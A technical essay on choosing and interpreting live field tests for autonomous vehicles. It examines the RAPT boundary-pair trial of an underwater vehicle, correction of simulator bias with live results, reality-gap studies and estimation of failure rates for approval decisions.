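The Iver2 was about 1.5 metres long and weighed 27 kilograms. It steered with four fins and navigated by GPS, a compass, an inertial unit and a Doppler velocity log, which measures speed over the seabed. It ran APL's own autonomy software in place of a system that a developer would supply to a test range. The mission kept its three survey areas, transmission window and recovery point, all within an operating area 3 kilometres square. The vehicle could skip the two waypoints along the way without failing the mission.

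The team sub-clustered the simulated runs to find boundary pairs and chose five, which made ten scenarios. According to Mullins, it picked the sub-boundaries that seemed most relevant to the vehicle's performance and easiest to reproduce in the field. It planned to run each scenario twice and kept four runs in reserve.

| Pair | In one scenario | In the other |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The vehicle keeps clear of a no-go area on its way to the first waypoint | It enters the no-go area, having neither steered round it nor given up the waypoint |
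| Waypoint | It gives up the second waypoint because a no-go area is too close | It heads for the waypoint and enters the no-go area |
| Survey | It completes the survey areas | It breaks off early to reach the transmission window |
| Return | After transmitting, it goes back to finish the last survey area | After transmitting, it goes to the recovery point |
| Transmission | It transmits before surveying, which saves enough fuel to finish | It runs short of fuel because it has to cross the area twice |

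The collision and waypoint pairs both test how the software weighs a waypoint against a no-go area. In the waypoint pair, the software gives up when the no-go area is very close but enters it when the area is a little farther away. This is clearly a fault, since the waypoint was optional. The other three pairs test decisions about time and fuel. In the return pair, a small difference in starting battery charge is enough to change the outcome. It also has a no-go area in a position the team considered particularly difficult.

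### Resampling around each test

RAPT's search samples most sub-boundaries sparsely, so the team could not be sure how far its scenarios were from the sub-boundaries it wanted to test, or whether the search had missed others nearby.

To find out, the team ran what Mullins calls a dithering study. The program made 2,000 new scenarios by adding normally distributed random amounts to the parameters of the chosen ones. The team simulated these and repeated the sub-clustering. If the 2,000 applies to each of the ten chosen scenarios, as his wording suggests, the check took 20,000 runs, or about 13% of the original budget.

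RAPT measures the distance to a boundary as the distance to the nearest run on the other side. The check changed these distances as follows:

| Pair | Distance before | Distances after, one per scenario | Nearest boundary after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.259 | 0.101 and 0.256 | the same |
| Waypoint | 0.340 | 0.050 and 0.042 | whether the vehicle resumes surveying after it transmits |
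| Survey | 0.247 | 0.050 and 0.042 | the same for one scenario, a neighbouring survey area's for the other |
| Return | 0.253 | 0.052 and 0.073 | the same |
| Transmission | 0.295 | 0.054 and 0.073 | the same |

If these distances are unweighted and the difference is spread equally over thirteen parameters, a distance of 0.25 means a difference of about 7% of each parameter's range, and 0.05 means about 1.4%.

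Adding runs nearly always shortens distances of this kind, because the nearest run on the other side can only get closer. The new figures still show how little margin the pairs had. The two transmission scenarios were 0.295 apart, but each had a run on the other side of the boundary within 0.073. If the boundary is roughly flat there, the two scenarios are at most 0.127 apart measured across it, and most of the difference between them runs along the boundary and does not affect the outcome. A tester who judged this pair's margin by the 0.295 would think it much safer against small errors than it was.

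Some rows of the published table may contain copying errors. The table repeats the survey pair's scenario numbers for the return pair and gives the waypoint and survey pairs the same distances.

### Orthogonal and parallel sub-boundaries

The check revealed sub-boundaries that the team had not known about, which Mullins divides into two kinds. Two sub-boundaries are *orthogonal* if a scenario can cross one without crossing the other. The waypoint pair was near a sub-boundary orthogonal to its own. The position of a no-go area determines whether the vehicle gives up the waypoint, and the vehicle's fuel estimate independently determines whether it resumes surveying after it transmits. If the real vehicle has more fuel than the simulated one, both scenarios may switch to resuming the survey, but they will still differ at the waypoint, so the team kept the pair unchanged.

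*Parallel* sub-boundaries separate thin, side-by-side regions, so a change in one direction crosses them one after another. In the survey pair, a very small change in the length of the transmission window increased the number of survey areas the vehicle completed from one to three.

Suppose the vehicle completes one area if the window lasts less than 40 minutes, two if it lasts 40 to 43, and three if it lasts longer. A pair of live runs at 42 and 44 minutes is meant to test the boundary at 43. If the live vehicle behaves as if the window were two minutes longer, both runs complete three areas and the tester sees no boundary. If it behaves as if the window were three minutes shorter, the runs complete one area and two. The outcomes differ, as expected, but the pair has tested the boundary at 40 minutes instead of the one at 43.

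The survey and return pairs both had parallel neighbours, so the team prepared modified versions of each with the two scenarios farther apart. For the survey pair, it lengthened the window in one scenario and shortened it in the other. For the return pair, it planned to raise the starting charge in one and lower it in the other. The team would run the originals first and switch to the modified versions only if the vehicle did not behave as predicted.

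### What happened on the water

The tide files were almost useless in the live tests, and the vehicle travelled at a different speed than in simulation. Together, these differences made the vehicle behave as if its time windows were later and its starting charge higher than the scenario specified.

Mullins calls this *execution bias*. Random variation scatters repeated runs of a scenario around a typical result, whereas execution bias shifts all runs in a similar way. He suggests treating it as a shift of every boundary in the scenario space:

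$$F_{\text{live}}(X) \approx F_{\text{sim}}(X + \delta),$$

where $\delta$ lists the amounts by which the live vehicle seems to differ from the scenario in each parameter. At Keyport, $\delta$ was positive for starting charge and for the timing of the window.

A single $\delta$ is probably too simple, because an error in the current depends on time and place. The shift would be smaller for a mission at slack water than for one at peak tide. Estimating the shift from live results is a separate statistical problem.

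The thesis is also inconsistent about the vehicle's speed. Its overview of the results describes the vehicle as faster than in the simulation, which matches its account of the waypoint pair, where the vehicle finished sooner and with more fuel than predicted. Its account of the survey pair and its closing discussion describe the vehicle as slower. "Faster" fits the overall bias better, because a faster vehicle reaches the transmission area sooner, as if the window opened later, and the reverse holds for a slower one. "Slower" could explain why the vehicle in the survey pair left for the transmission area earlier than predicted, since it would need more time to get there. Using the Keyport results to correct a simulator would require the vehicle's speed logs.

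| Pair | Result of the original scenarios | Result after modification |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Matched the simulated behaviour directly | not needed |
| Waypoint | The vehicle gave up or kept the waypoint as predicted, but the rest of its route differed | not needed |
| Survey | Both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary | The boundary appeared |
| Return | Both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary | The boundary appeared, but one vehicle turned for home earlier than simulated |
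| Transmission | Matched the simulation, in a single run of the pair before unsafe weather | not needed |

The resampling had already shown that the route in the waypoint pair could change as it did. For the return pair, the team moved one scenario to the intended side of the boundary by reducing its starting charge, but Mullins admits that they had underestimated how sensitive the boundary was to fuel and to the timing of the transmission. The thesis gives two different accounts of how the team modified the survey pair, one in which they changed the length of the window and another in which they reduced the fuel.

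### How far apart to place a pair

A hypothetical one-parameter example shows why the survey and return pairs failed at first. Suppose that the simulated vehicle completes its mission if it starts with more than 16% charge, and that the live vehicle behaves as if it had 3 percentage points more charge.

| Starting charge | Simulated result | Live vehicle behaves as if it had | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|
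| 12% | failure | 15% | failure |
| 15% | failure | 18% | success |
| 17% | success | 20% | success |
| 20% | success | 23% | success |

A pair at 15% and 17% succeeds twice, so it shows no boundary. A pair at 12% and 20% still straddles the threshold, which for the live vehicle is 13%. In general, a pair at $16-a$ and $16+b$ still straddles the live threshold as long as the bias $\delta$ satisfies

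$$-b < \delta < a .$$

The close pair tolerates a bias of less than one point in either direction, and the wide pair almost four. Only distance across the boundary protects against bias, so moving the two scenarios apart in parameters that don't affect the outcome doesn't help.

The wide pair locates the threshold to within 8 points instead of 2, but further runs can narrow this. Runs at 16% and then 14% both succeed, so the four runs place the live threshold between 12% and 14%.

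Starting with the close pair doesn't necessarily waste runs. If the runs at 15% and 17% both succeed, the live threshold is below 15%. A third run at 12% then fails, which places the threshold between 12% and 15%. The team followed this order at Keyport, and it works if the tester can change a scenario on the spot. A tester who has to fix every scenario weeks ahead should choose the wide pair.

Live tests need to be even farther from the boundary when results vary randomly. Suppose the vehicle's effective charge varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. At 12% charge, the vehicle then succeeds about 16% of the time, so two runs both fail only about 71% of the time. At 10%, it would fail about 99.9% of the time, but it may not have enough charge to return.

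Parallel boundaries limit how far apart the two scenarios in a pair can be. If two thresholds are 3 points apart, no pair can have 4 points of margin on each side of one threshold without also crossing the other. A tester then has to measure the bias first, accept a pair that crosses both thresholds, or choose another boundary.

The collision and waypoint pairs were less sensitive to changes in fuel or timing because their boundaries depend mainly on the position of a no-go area. The transmission pair depends on both fuel and timing and still matched, but one run of each scenario isn't enough to tell how close it came to crossing the boundary.

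### Were the predictions confirmed?

Mullins concludes that the team predicted the behaviour in every scenario it tested, either in the original search or in the resampling, and that the test confirmed the boundaries on real hardware. There is good evidence that the vehicle's software makes these decisions both at sea and in simulation. For the collision and transmission pairs, the live paths closely resembled the simulated ones, which is unlikely to have happened by chance.

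The claim about prediction is weaker because the resampling predicted several behaviours for some scenarios. For the survey pair, it predicted that the vehicle might complete one, two or three survey areas, so hardly any live result could have contradicted it. The original scenarios of the survey and return pairs did not show the boundary, and the modified scenarios tested the easier claim that a boundary lies somewhere within a wider interval. In the team's favour, it had identified the pairs at risk and prepared the modifications before the test.

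There were also few runs. If a scenario gives the same outcome in both of two runs, the true chance of that outcome could still be as low as 22%, at 95% confidence. With one run, it could be as low as 5%. Mullins does not report how many runs each scenario received, or how far each boundary had shifted in battery charge or minutes.

The choice of tests also favoured agreement between simulation and live results. The team preferred sub-boundaries that it expected to reproduce, and left out software faults that appeared only at random because they needed more time on the water than it had. APL had also written the autonomy software, so its engineers understood the vehicle's decisions better than a range crew testing someone else's software would. The test choices were reasonable for a demonstration to the tool's sponsor, but the test did not measure how often RAPT's predictions would hold for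 an unfamiliar vehicle.

### Testing where the simulation shows no failures

All ten Keyport scenarios lay close to a boundary, so the test gave almost no information about the regions where the simulated vehicle always succeeded. Mullins and colleagues would skip those regions because the outcomes there are already certain, but that certainty comes from the simulator, and a live test is supposed to find the simulator's errors.

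*Mind the Gap!* (2021) gives evidence that failures missed by simulation can be common. It ran three neural-network driving models around one track, in simulation and on a 1/16-scale physical car, while disturbing the camera images with noise, blur, simulated weather and brightness changes. Of the 86 tests that succeeded in simulation, 25 (29%) failed on the physical car. The share ranged from 1 of 19 for one model to 16 of 37 for another. The 29% probably overstates the danger in the middle of a safe region, because the disturbed images were already difficult and some of the successes may have been narrow. It also comes from a small car that steers by camera, so it can't be applied to an underwater vehicle.

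One argument for boundary tests is that a few runs in a safe region prove little. If all 24 runs were ordinary missions and every one succeeded, the team could rule out only failure rates above about 12%. A boundary pair can reveal a shift in the boundary in two runs.

Boundary tests also check the simulator where small errors are easiest to see. If the live vehicle changes its decision where the simulation predicts, execution bias is unlikely to be large enough to cause failure far from the boundary. A 3-point shift in battery level, for example, cannot make a vehicle fail at 60% charge. But a mechanism the simulator lacks, such as a real sonar's false echoes, might cause a failure anywhere.

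A sensible compromise is to reserve some runs for the safe regions. Suppose a team uses sixteen runs for four pairs and eight for scenarios drawn at random from those regions. If 29% of these scenarios fail live, as on the small car, the chance of seeing at least one failure in the eight runs is 94%. If 2% fail, the chance is 15%. Eight runs can therefore detect a simulator that is badly wrong, but they can't show that failures are rare.

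### How other teams choose track tests

Mullins describes Keyport as the first study to generate field tests with search-based methods. Later teams have tried other ways of choosing them. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, took simulated scenarios for a car to the GoMentum proving ground and deliberately included three kinds: failures, marginal cases and robustly safe ones. They made 23 runs of seven scenarios:

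| Kind of scenario in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 8 | 5 |
| Marginal or robustly safe | 15 | 1 |

The one unsafe run in the second row came from a marginal scenario, as expected if the simulator is reasonably faithful. The safe runs also test the simulator in a way that Keyport could not. However, at most 14 of the runs were robustly safe, so the absence of failures among them rules out only failure rates above about 19%. Three simulated failures did not recur on the track, so simulated failures need checking too.

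A tester can also rank the simulated successes and run only the doubtful ones. *Mind the Gap!* estimated how uncertain each driving model was about its steering during the simulated run and compared the result with the median. Running only the tests above the median would have taken 42 physical tests instead of 86 and caught 21 of the 25 failures on the physical car. A random choice of 42 would have caught about 12. The paper reports that 5% of failures were missed, but it divides the four missed failures by all 86 tests. They make up 16% of the 25 failures.

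This ranking uses the software's own uncertainty, so it needs access to the model, which a black-box tester does not have. Such a tester could rank scenarios by RAPT's distance to the boundary instead, but that distance measures how close a scenario is to a change in simulated behaviour. A scenario far from every simulated boundary can still cause errors in a real sensor.

Other methods pick tests to estimate overall performance. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) selects the small set of scenarios that best represents the rest and gives each one a weight in the final result. If three tests have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the vehicle crashes only in the last, the estimated crash rate is 20%. When tested on scenarios where another car cuts in, this method reduced the error and variance of the estimate compared with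 conventional methods, especially when very few tests were possible.

The choice of scenarios depends on surrogate models of vehicles, which predict how various kinds of driver would fare. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) assumes that the tested vehicle is a mixture of several such models, from aggressive to conservative:

$$P_{m^*}(A \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{s} c_i\, P_{m_i}(A \mid x), \qquad c_i > 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{s} c_i = 1,$$

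where $P_{m_i}(A \mid x)$ is the chance that model $i$ has a given outcome $A$, such as a crash, in scenario $x$. The method looks for tests that keep the error small for every possible mixture, since nobody knows the weights $c_i$ beforehand.

Under this assumption, the tested vehicle's chance of crashing always lies between the lowest and highest chances among the models. If no model ever crashes in a scenario, the mixture cannot crash there either, so a live test of that scenario seems uninformative. The method will represent the whole scenario space better than five boundary pairs, but, like boundary tests, it will not find a fault that all its models lack.

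Any fixed set of tests can also lose its value once developers know it. *Testing predictive automated driving systems* (2022) argues that proving-ground tests are essential for checking how faithful a simulation is, but warns that developers can overfit to any testing method, on a track or in simulation, if they know the conditions beforehand. Boundary pairs are especially vulnerable, because a developer who receives a pair from the range can adjust the software until that no-go area or battery charge no longer causes trouble, while the same fault remains slightly farther along the boundary. A range can guard against this by selecting its live scenarios after the developer has frozen the software, and by choosing new pairs on the same boundary for each retest.

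## Correcting the simulated boundary with live results

At Keyport, the RAPT team corrected for execution bias by hand. Mullins suggests that a tool should estimate the bias automatically during testing and adjust the remaining predictions for it. The tool would have at most a few dozen live runs to learn from, so it would need a simple model of how the live vehicle differs from the simulated one.

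### One shift for the whole map

The simplest model is Mullins's constant shift, in which the live vehicle in scenario $X$ behaves like the simulated one in $X + \delta$. In the earlier battery example, the simulated vehicle succeeds if it starts with more than 16% charge. A live success at charge $c_s$ and a live failure at charge $c_f$ then bracket the shift:

$$16 - c_s < \delta \le 16 - c_f .$$

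A success at 15% and a failure at 12% put $\delta$ between 1 and 4 percentage points. A third run at 13.5% halves this range whether it succeeds or fails.

The tester can then shift the whole map by $\delta$. With $\delta = 2.5$, the result of a simulated run at 60% charge becomes the prediction for a live run at 57.5%. This takes no new simulations and corrects even boundaries that no live run has tested. It leaves a gap at the top of the charge range, because live scenarios above 97.5% would correspond to simulated ones above 100%. The shift works only for numerical parameters, so it can't correct an error that depends on the order of the survey areas.

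The bracket is certain to contain the true shift only if results never vary at random. Suppose the vehicle's effective charge varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and every shift was equally plausible beforehand. After the success at 15% and the failure at 12%, the true shift still has about a one in four chance of lying outside the bracket. Repeating both runs and getting the same results reduces this chance to about one in eight.

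At Keyport, the bias affected timing as well as charge, and one boundary cannot separate the two. Suppose the vehicle completes a survey area if $c + 0.5t > 40$, where $c$ is its charge and $t$ is the number of minutes until the transmission window opens. Live runs on this boundary bracket only the combination $\delta_c + 0.5\,\delta_t$. If that lies between 4 and 6, and the battery boundary puts $\delta_c$ between 1 and 4, then $\delta_t$ could be anywhere from 0 to 10 minutes. Estimating a shift in several parameters takes at least one boundary per parameter, each with a different orientation. The field-test mission had twelve numerical parameters, so estimating a shift in all of them would take at least twelve boundaries, and the team tested five.

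### A correction that varies over the scenario space

Shifting the simulated boundary by a constant amount is wrong if the simulator's error depends on the conditions. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) gave a small indoor car and its simulated copy the same steering commands. On left turns, the real car's turning radius averaged 1.79 metres, and the simulated car's was 0.81 metres smaller. On right turns, the simulated car's radius was only 0.16 metres smaller than the real car's.

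Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, introduced the standard way to handle such errors. In its basic form, the live score is

$$Y_{\text{live}}(X) = f(X, \theta) + b(X) + \varepsilon .$$

Here $f$ is the simulator's score, $\theta$ is the simulator settings that nobody knows exactly, such as hull drag, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. The *discrepancy function* $b(X)$ is the error that remains with the best settings, which can vary by scenario. *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) explains that the model needs this term because no settings make a simulator match the real system for every input. Kennedy and O'Hagan model $b$ as a Gaussian process and estimate it together with $\theta$ from the live data.

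As an example, take a score for the fuel reserve at the recovery point, where the vehicle succeeds if the reserve is above zero. The settings are fixed, and before any live run the tester expects the simulator to be off by 0 ± 4 points (one standard deviation). A live run then returns with 8% in reserve where the simulator predicted 5%, and live results vary at random by about 1 point. The model corrects other scenarios according to how strongly their errors correlate with the error in this one:

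| Scenario | Correlation | Simulated reserve | Corrected reserve | Chance of success before the live run | Chance of success after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one run live | 1 | 5% | 7.8 ± 1.0% | 89% | almost 100% |
| Nearby | 0.8 | 1% | 3.3 ± 2.5% | 60% | 90% |
| Distant | 0.1 | −2% | −1.7 ± 4.0% | 31% | 33% |

The live run has a large effect on the nearby scenario and almost none on the distant one. A constant correction would have added the same 3 points to all three scenarios.

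The model cannot easily separate wrong settings from discrepancy. If a live vehicle uses more energy than the simulated one, the simulated drag may be too low, or the drag may be right and the discrepancy negative. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017) cites a proof by Tuo and Wu that the method can produce unreasonable estimates of the settings. This ambiguity does little harm near the live runs, where both explanations predict the same scores, but it matters in currents stronger than any the tester has tried. There, a higher drag setting predicts that the original simulation's error will keep growing, while the modeled discrepancy fades back to zero.

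For a score that changes gradually, a small shift is a special case of a discrepancy, because

$$F(X+\delta) \approx F(X) + \nabla F(X)\cdot\delta .$$

Suppose the simulated score jumps from −1 below a threshold of 16% to +1 above it, and the live score makes the same jump at 13%. The discrepancy then has to be exactly 2 between 13% and 16% and zero everywhere else, which a smooth Gaussian process cannot reproduce. A shift describes the same change with one number. Shifts therefore suit boundaries where the software changes its decision, while discrepancy functions suit scores that change gradually, such as fuel or position error.

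### Choosing the next run, live or simulated

Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual vs. Real*, put simulated and physical runs into one Gaussian process. They were tuning a controller for a cart that balances a pole, but the model carries over to scenarios. It treats the live score as the simulated score plus an error, with the kernel

$$k = k_{\text{sim}}(X, X') + s\,s'\,k_{\text{err}}(X, X'),$$

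where $s$ is 1 for a live run and 0 for a simulated one. Two live runs share both terms. A simulated run shares only the first, so it tells the model nothing about the simulator's error.

The program chooses the run that provides the most information per unit of effort, which can include time and wear on the hardware. If it ignored effort, it would always choose a live run. Marco and colleagues measure information about the best controller setting, but variance is enough to show how the choice works. Suppose that, for one scenario, the model's variance is 9 for the simulated score and 16 for the error, and that a live run takes 50 times as much effort as a simulated one. A simulated run removes 9 units of variance for one unit of effort, while a live run removes 25 for 50 units, or 0.5 per unit, so the program simulates first. Simulating the same scenario again would remove no variance, so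 the program then chooses the live run.

The tester can map a boundary by applying the straddle rule, $1.96\sigma - |\mu - t|$, to the corrected predictions. In the fuel example, with a threshold of zero, the value is −5.9 for the scenario already run, 1.7 for the nearby one and 6.1 for the distant one. The next live run goes to the distant scenario because it has the highest value. The simulator predicts failure there, so the effort for that run should include the risk of losing the vehicle.

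On the cart, Marco and colleagues' method found good controllers with fewer physical experiments than a search on the hardware alone. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) is closer to boundary mapping because it predicts which external conditions make a system fail. Adding a few demonstrations on the real system to a predictor based only on simulation raised its accuracy from 11% to 89% in one example and from 36% to 100% in the other. The method targets failures caused by the gap between simulation and reality, so a tester with a good simulator would probably see a smaller benefit.

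### How often track results matched the simulation

How much the simulated boundary needs correcting depends on how often its predictions hold in live tests. In the track test by Fremont and colleagues, a car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy stepped out, hesitated and walked on. A run was unsafe if the dummy came within 2.5 metres of the car's centre. Simulation was right about 62.5% of the runs it predicted to be unsafe (95% interval 24% to 91%) and 93.3% of those it predicted to be safe (68% to 99.8%). The intervals are wide because there were so few runs. Only five of the 15 runs predicted to be safe used the two robustly safe cases. None of the five was unsafe, but that rules out only failure rates above about 45%.

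Part of the mismatch arose because a person had to start the test dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To separate such errors from the simulator's own, Fremont and colleagues recovered the parameters of four track runs from the recordings and simulated each run five times. The real and simulated paths still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at their worst point, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. Before estimating a correction, other teams could also rerun the simulator with the conditions that actually occurred. At Keyport, this would have meant replacing the tide files with measured currents.

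Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call a simulated failure that does not recur a false alarm, and use the term false confidence when simulation misses a real failure. Few studies measure both:

| Study | Vehicle | Simulated failures that recurred live | Simulated successes that held live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues, 2020 | full-size car | 5 of 8 | 14 of 15 |
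| *Mind the Gap!*, 2021 | 1/16-scale car | not tested | 61 of 86 |
| Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025 | small indoor car | 0 of 5 | 17 of 24 |
| *Uncovering Failures*, 2026 | six-rotor drone | 4 of 6 | not tested |

The counts for the indoor car combine two driving systems in three scenes. One system, a neural network that steers from camera images, left the track in all five simulated runs of one scene and in none of the five real ones. In another scene, it passed all three simulated runs and failed all three real ones. Because the simulator erred in opposite directions for the same car, a single correction probably wouldn't work for both scenes.

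The drone results come from *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), which looked for faults in how a drone switches between flight modes. The team found eight faults in simulation and tried six of them in the field, where four recurred. In one of those four, the drone nearly crashed and the pilot had to take over. The two faults that did not recur both involved a geofence, a virtual fence around the permitted flying area. The simulated drone ignored a pilot's command after crossing the geofence, but the real drone obeyed. The real geofence also often triggered earlier than expected. Shifting the simulated boundary could correct for the early trigger but not for the ignored command.

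Studies of vessels usually compare paths instead of counting failures. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) ran the same control software in simulation and on a one-metre model ship that had to visit the corners of a square. The position error was about 6 centimetres in simulation and 18 in the basin, mainly because the simulation left out thruster dynamics and disturbances. *Solgenia* (2025) reports that, in one experiment with a larger vessel, the real run used 4.2 kilojoules more energy than the simulation and was 0.34 metres less accurate. The simulation was too optimistic in both studies, and a discrepancy function could correct this. Neither result shows whether a vessel's decisions change at the points where the simulation predicts they will.

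### Too few runs to separate bias from noise

The pedestrian test shows how a reasonable correction can make predictions worse. Fremont and colleagues' published distances imply that the real car stayed an average of 1.5 metres farther from the dummy than the simulated one did. Adding 1.5 metres to every simulated distance would make the simulator predict success in both failure cases. The corrected simulator would mispredict 6 of the 23 runs, compared with 4 for the original.

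The cause is scatter between live runs of the same case, which had a standard deviation of about 2.6 metres. In one case the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. A corrected map should therefore give each case's probability of an unsafe run instead of labelling it safe or unsafe. With the same correction and scatter, one of the failure cases has a 31% chance of an unsafe run and one of the robustly safe cases has a 3% chance, so the map still ranks them correctly.

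These runs also can't show whether the bias differs between cases. The average error per case ranged from 1.2 metres too close to 3.7 metres too far, but scatter alone would produce differences that large about a quarter of the time. Measuring the bias in a single case to within a metre would take about 26 runs. In Fremont and colleagues' tests, setup took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day.

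### When the simulation lacks a failure mode

More live runs do little to correct the simulated boundary if the real system fails in a way that the simulated one cannot. The indoor car's other driving system found obstacles with a depth sensor. In one scene it failed in 4 of 8 real runs and in none of the 8 simulated ones. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car passed all eight runs, so the failures came from perception errors that the simulated sensor did not make. No shift could have produced the missing failures, because no simulated run in that scene failed. A discrepancy function would lower the predicted score around each live failure, but it could not predict where else the sensor would miss an obstacle.

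*A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) also acknowledges that its search can predict only the failures that its simulator models. The remedy is to change the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues blended virtual objects into a real car's sensor data as it drove, which reproduced the real number of failures in all six combinations of driving system and scene. Developers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) also judged that a simulator good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing.

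A tester can look for a missing mode by comparing each live run's scores with the simulated ones. If a live run has a combination of scores that no simulated run had, no correction to the existing map would have predicted it.

Contradictory results are another warning, such as a success at 12% charge and a failure at 15% in the battery example, which no constant shift alone can explain. If effective charge varies by 1 point between runs, this pair of results has at most a 0.4% chance under any shift, so the tester should suspect a missing mode or a bias that changes between runs. If it varies by 3 points, the chance is up to 10%, and the tester would have to repeat both runs before drawing a conclusion.

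## What a boundary map can show in an approval decision

An official deciding whether to approve a vehicle usually wants to know how often it will fail in service. A boundary map alone cannot show this, even after the tester has corrected it with live results, because it contains no information about which conditions the vehicle will meet.

### Why 57% is not a failure rate

Of the roughly 123,000 usable runs that the RAPT team simulated before Keyport, 57% broke a safety rule. That figure depends heavily on how the team chose its runs. Mullins gave 80% of the budget to the adaptive search, which places runs around boundaries, where roughly half fail however good the vehicle is. If exactly half of the adaptive runs fail and the other 20% of runs are sampled uniformly, a vehicle that fails in 1% of the scenario space fails in 40.2% of all runs, and one that fails in 10% of the space fails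 in 42%.

The 57% failure rate doesn't determine how much of the scenario space fails, because Mullins reports it for the global and adaptive runs together. If both kinds lost the same share of runs to invalid scenarios and cluster faults, the global runs made up a fifth of the data. The combined rate would then be 57% if all the global runs succeeded and 71% of the adaptive runs failed, or if all the global runs failed and 46% of the adaptive runs did. The published figure is therefore consistent with any share of the scenario space failing, from 0 to 100%.

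If the global runs were uniform, they alone would settle this, but they would still describe only the ranges in the configuration files. Uniform sampling makes a launch at 15% charge as likely as one at any other charge in the range, but few crews would launch with so little.

### Weighting runs by real conditions

To get a failure rate, the tester counts each run according to how common its conditions are in service and how heavily the search sampled them. If $p(X)$ is the probability density of real conditions and $q(X)$ the density from which the $N$ runs came, the estimate is

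$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(X_i)\,\mathbf{1}[F(X_i)\ \text{is a failure}], \qquad w(X) = \frac{p(X)}{q(X)} .$$

In this invented example, only the current matters, and 10,000 runs happen to produce the same 57%:

| Current | Runs | Failures | Share that fail | Days in area A | Days in area B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m/s | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 70% | 20% |
| 1 to 2 m/s | 3,000 | 900 | 30% | 25% | 40% |
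| 2 to 3 m/s | 6,000 | 4,800 | 80% | 5% | 40% |
| All runs | 10,000 | 5,720 | 57% | | |

In area A, a run in the calmest band has a weight of 0.70/0.10 = 7, and a run in the strongest current has a weight of 0.05/0.60, or about 0.08. The same runs give an estimated failure rate of 12.9% in area A and 44.4% in area B.

Most of the sampling error in area A's rate comes from the calm band. The 1,000 runs there contribute a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, while the 6,000 runs in the strongest current contribute 0.03. To improve the estimate, a tester should add runs in the calm band, where the vehicle nearly always succeeds and a boundary search puts the fewest runs.

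The calculation needs three things that a boundary search does not provide:

- **The joint distribution of real conditions.** Separate frequencies for each parameter are not enough. If a failure needs both a strong current and a short transmission window, and each occurs on 10% of missions, the two coincide on 1% of missions if they are independent and on 10% if they always occur together.
- **The sampling density $q$.** RAPT's search has no simple formula for it. In safe areas where the search places no runs, $q$ is zero and the weight is undefined.
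- **Typical runs within each band.** Grouping runs into bands avoids the need for $q$, but an adaptive search crowds its runs around any failures it finds, so the 2% in the calm band could be several times too high.

The simplest remedy is to estimate the rate using only the uniform runs, weighted by $p$, or new scenarios drawn at random from real conditions. Either estimate still depends on the simulator and on whether the runs reached every important failure region.

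Unlike a single failure rate, a map can support a restricted approval. In area B, approving the vehicle only for currents under 2 m/s would cut its failure rate from 44% to 21% but rule out operation on two days in five. A 1 m/s limit would cut the rate to 2% but rule out four days in five. Mullins and colleagues similarly describe RAPT's purpose as identifying safe operating envelopes for decision-making systems.

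### Methods built to estimate the rate

If the tester already knew which scenarios fail, the ideal plan would be to sample only those, in proportion to how often each occurs. Every run would then have the same weight, equal to the failure rate. Practical methods use a surrogate to approximate this plan.

Test libraries for connected and automated vehicles rank scenarios by multiplying how often each occurs on the road by how likely a model vehicle is to crash in it. A cut-in that occurs once in 1,000 trips and causes a crash half the time scores 0.0005. One that always causes a crash but occurs once in a million trips scores 0.000001, so it gets far fewer tests, even though a boundary search might give both equal priority. The tester samples mostly from the library and occasionally from outside it, so every scenario has some chance of being tested and its importance weight stays finite. Adaptive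 versions update the model as results arrive, because the tested vehicle may fail in different scenarios from the model vehicle.

The 2023 Bayesian safety validation method, by Moss and colleagues, chooses runs with three rules. The first explores where the surrogate is uncertain, the second refines the predicted boundary, and the third samples predicted failures according to how likely they are in operation. The method then estimates the failure probability by importance sampling on the surrogate, which takes very little compute per scenario. The second rule serves much the same purpose as RAPT's search, but the other two keep the runs from concentrating only on boundaries. Errors in the surrogate still affect the estimate. In the example above, if the surrogate missed a pocket of failures that affects 1% of calm days, the estimate for area A would be 0.7 percentage points too low.

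The 2024 work on state-dependent importance sampling handles disturbances that occur throughout a run, such as gusts, by making the sampling at each moment depend on the system's state. A map of starting conditions can show these disturbances only indirectly, as random variation that widens a boundary into a band.

### Comparing two versions of the software

Rerunning a boundary pair on updated software takes only two runs and shows whether the threshold has moved past either scenario. It cannot reveal a new fault far from that boundary, so the tester also needs a fresh random sample of the whole space.

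According to Uncrewed Systems Technology (2023), the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy paid for a graphical interface to RAPT that helps engineers see where a software change has improved performance and where it has not. The location matters because an update can lower the average failure rate while creating failures in conditions a particular unit operates in every day.

When results vary at random, the comparison needs a control. If a tester reruns 1,000 scenarios that each succeed half the time, about 500 outcomes should change even if the update did nothing. Rerunning only past failures can also make an update that changed nothing look like a large improvement. If the old software succeeds 80% of the time in some scenarios and the tester picks the ones where it happened to fail, about four out of five will pass when rerun. The tester can correct for this by running the old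 version again on the same scenarios alongside the new one, since both will pass at about the same rate if the update did nothing.

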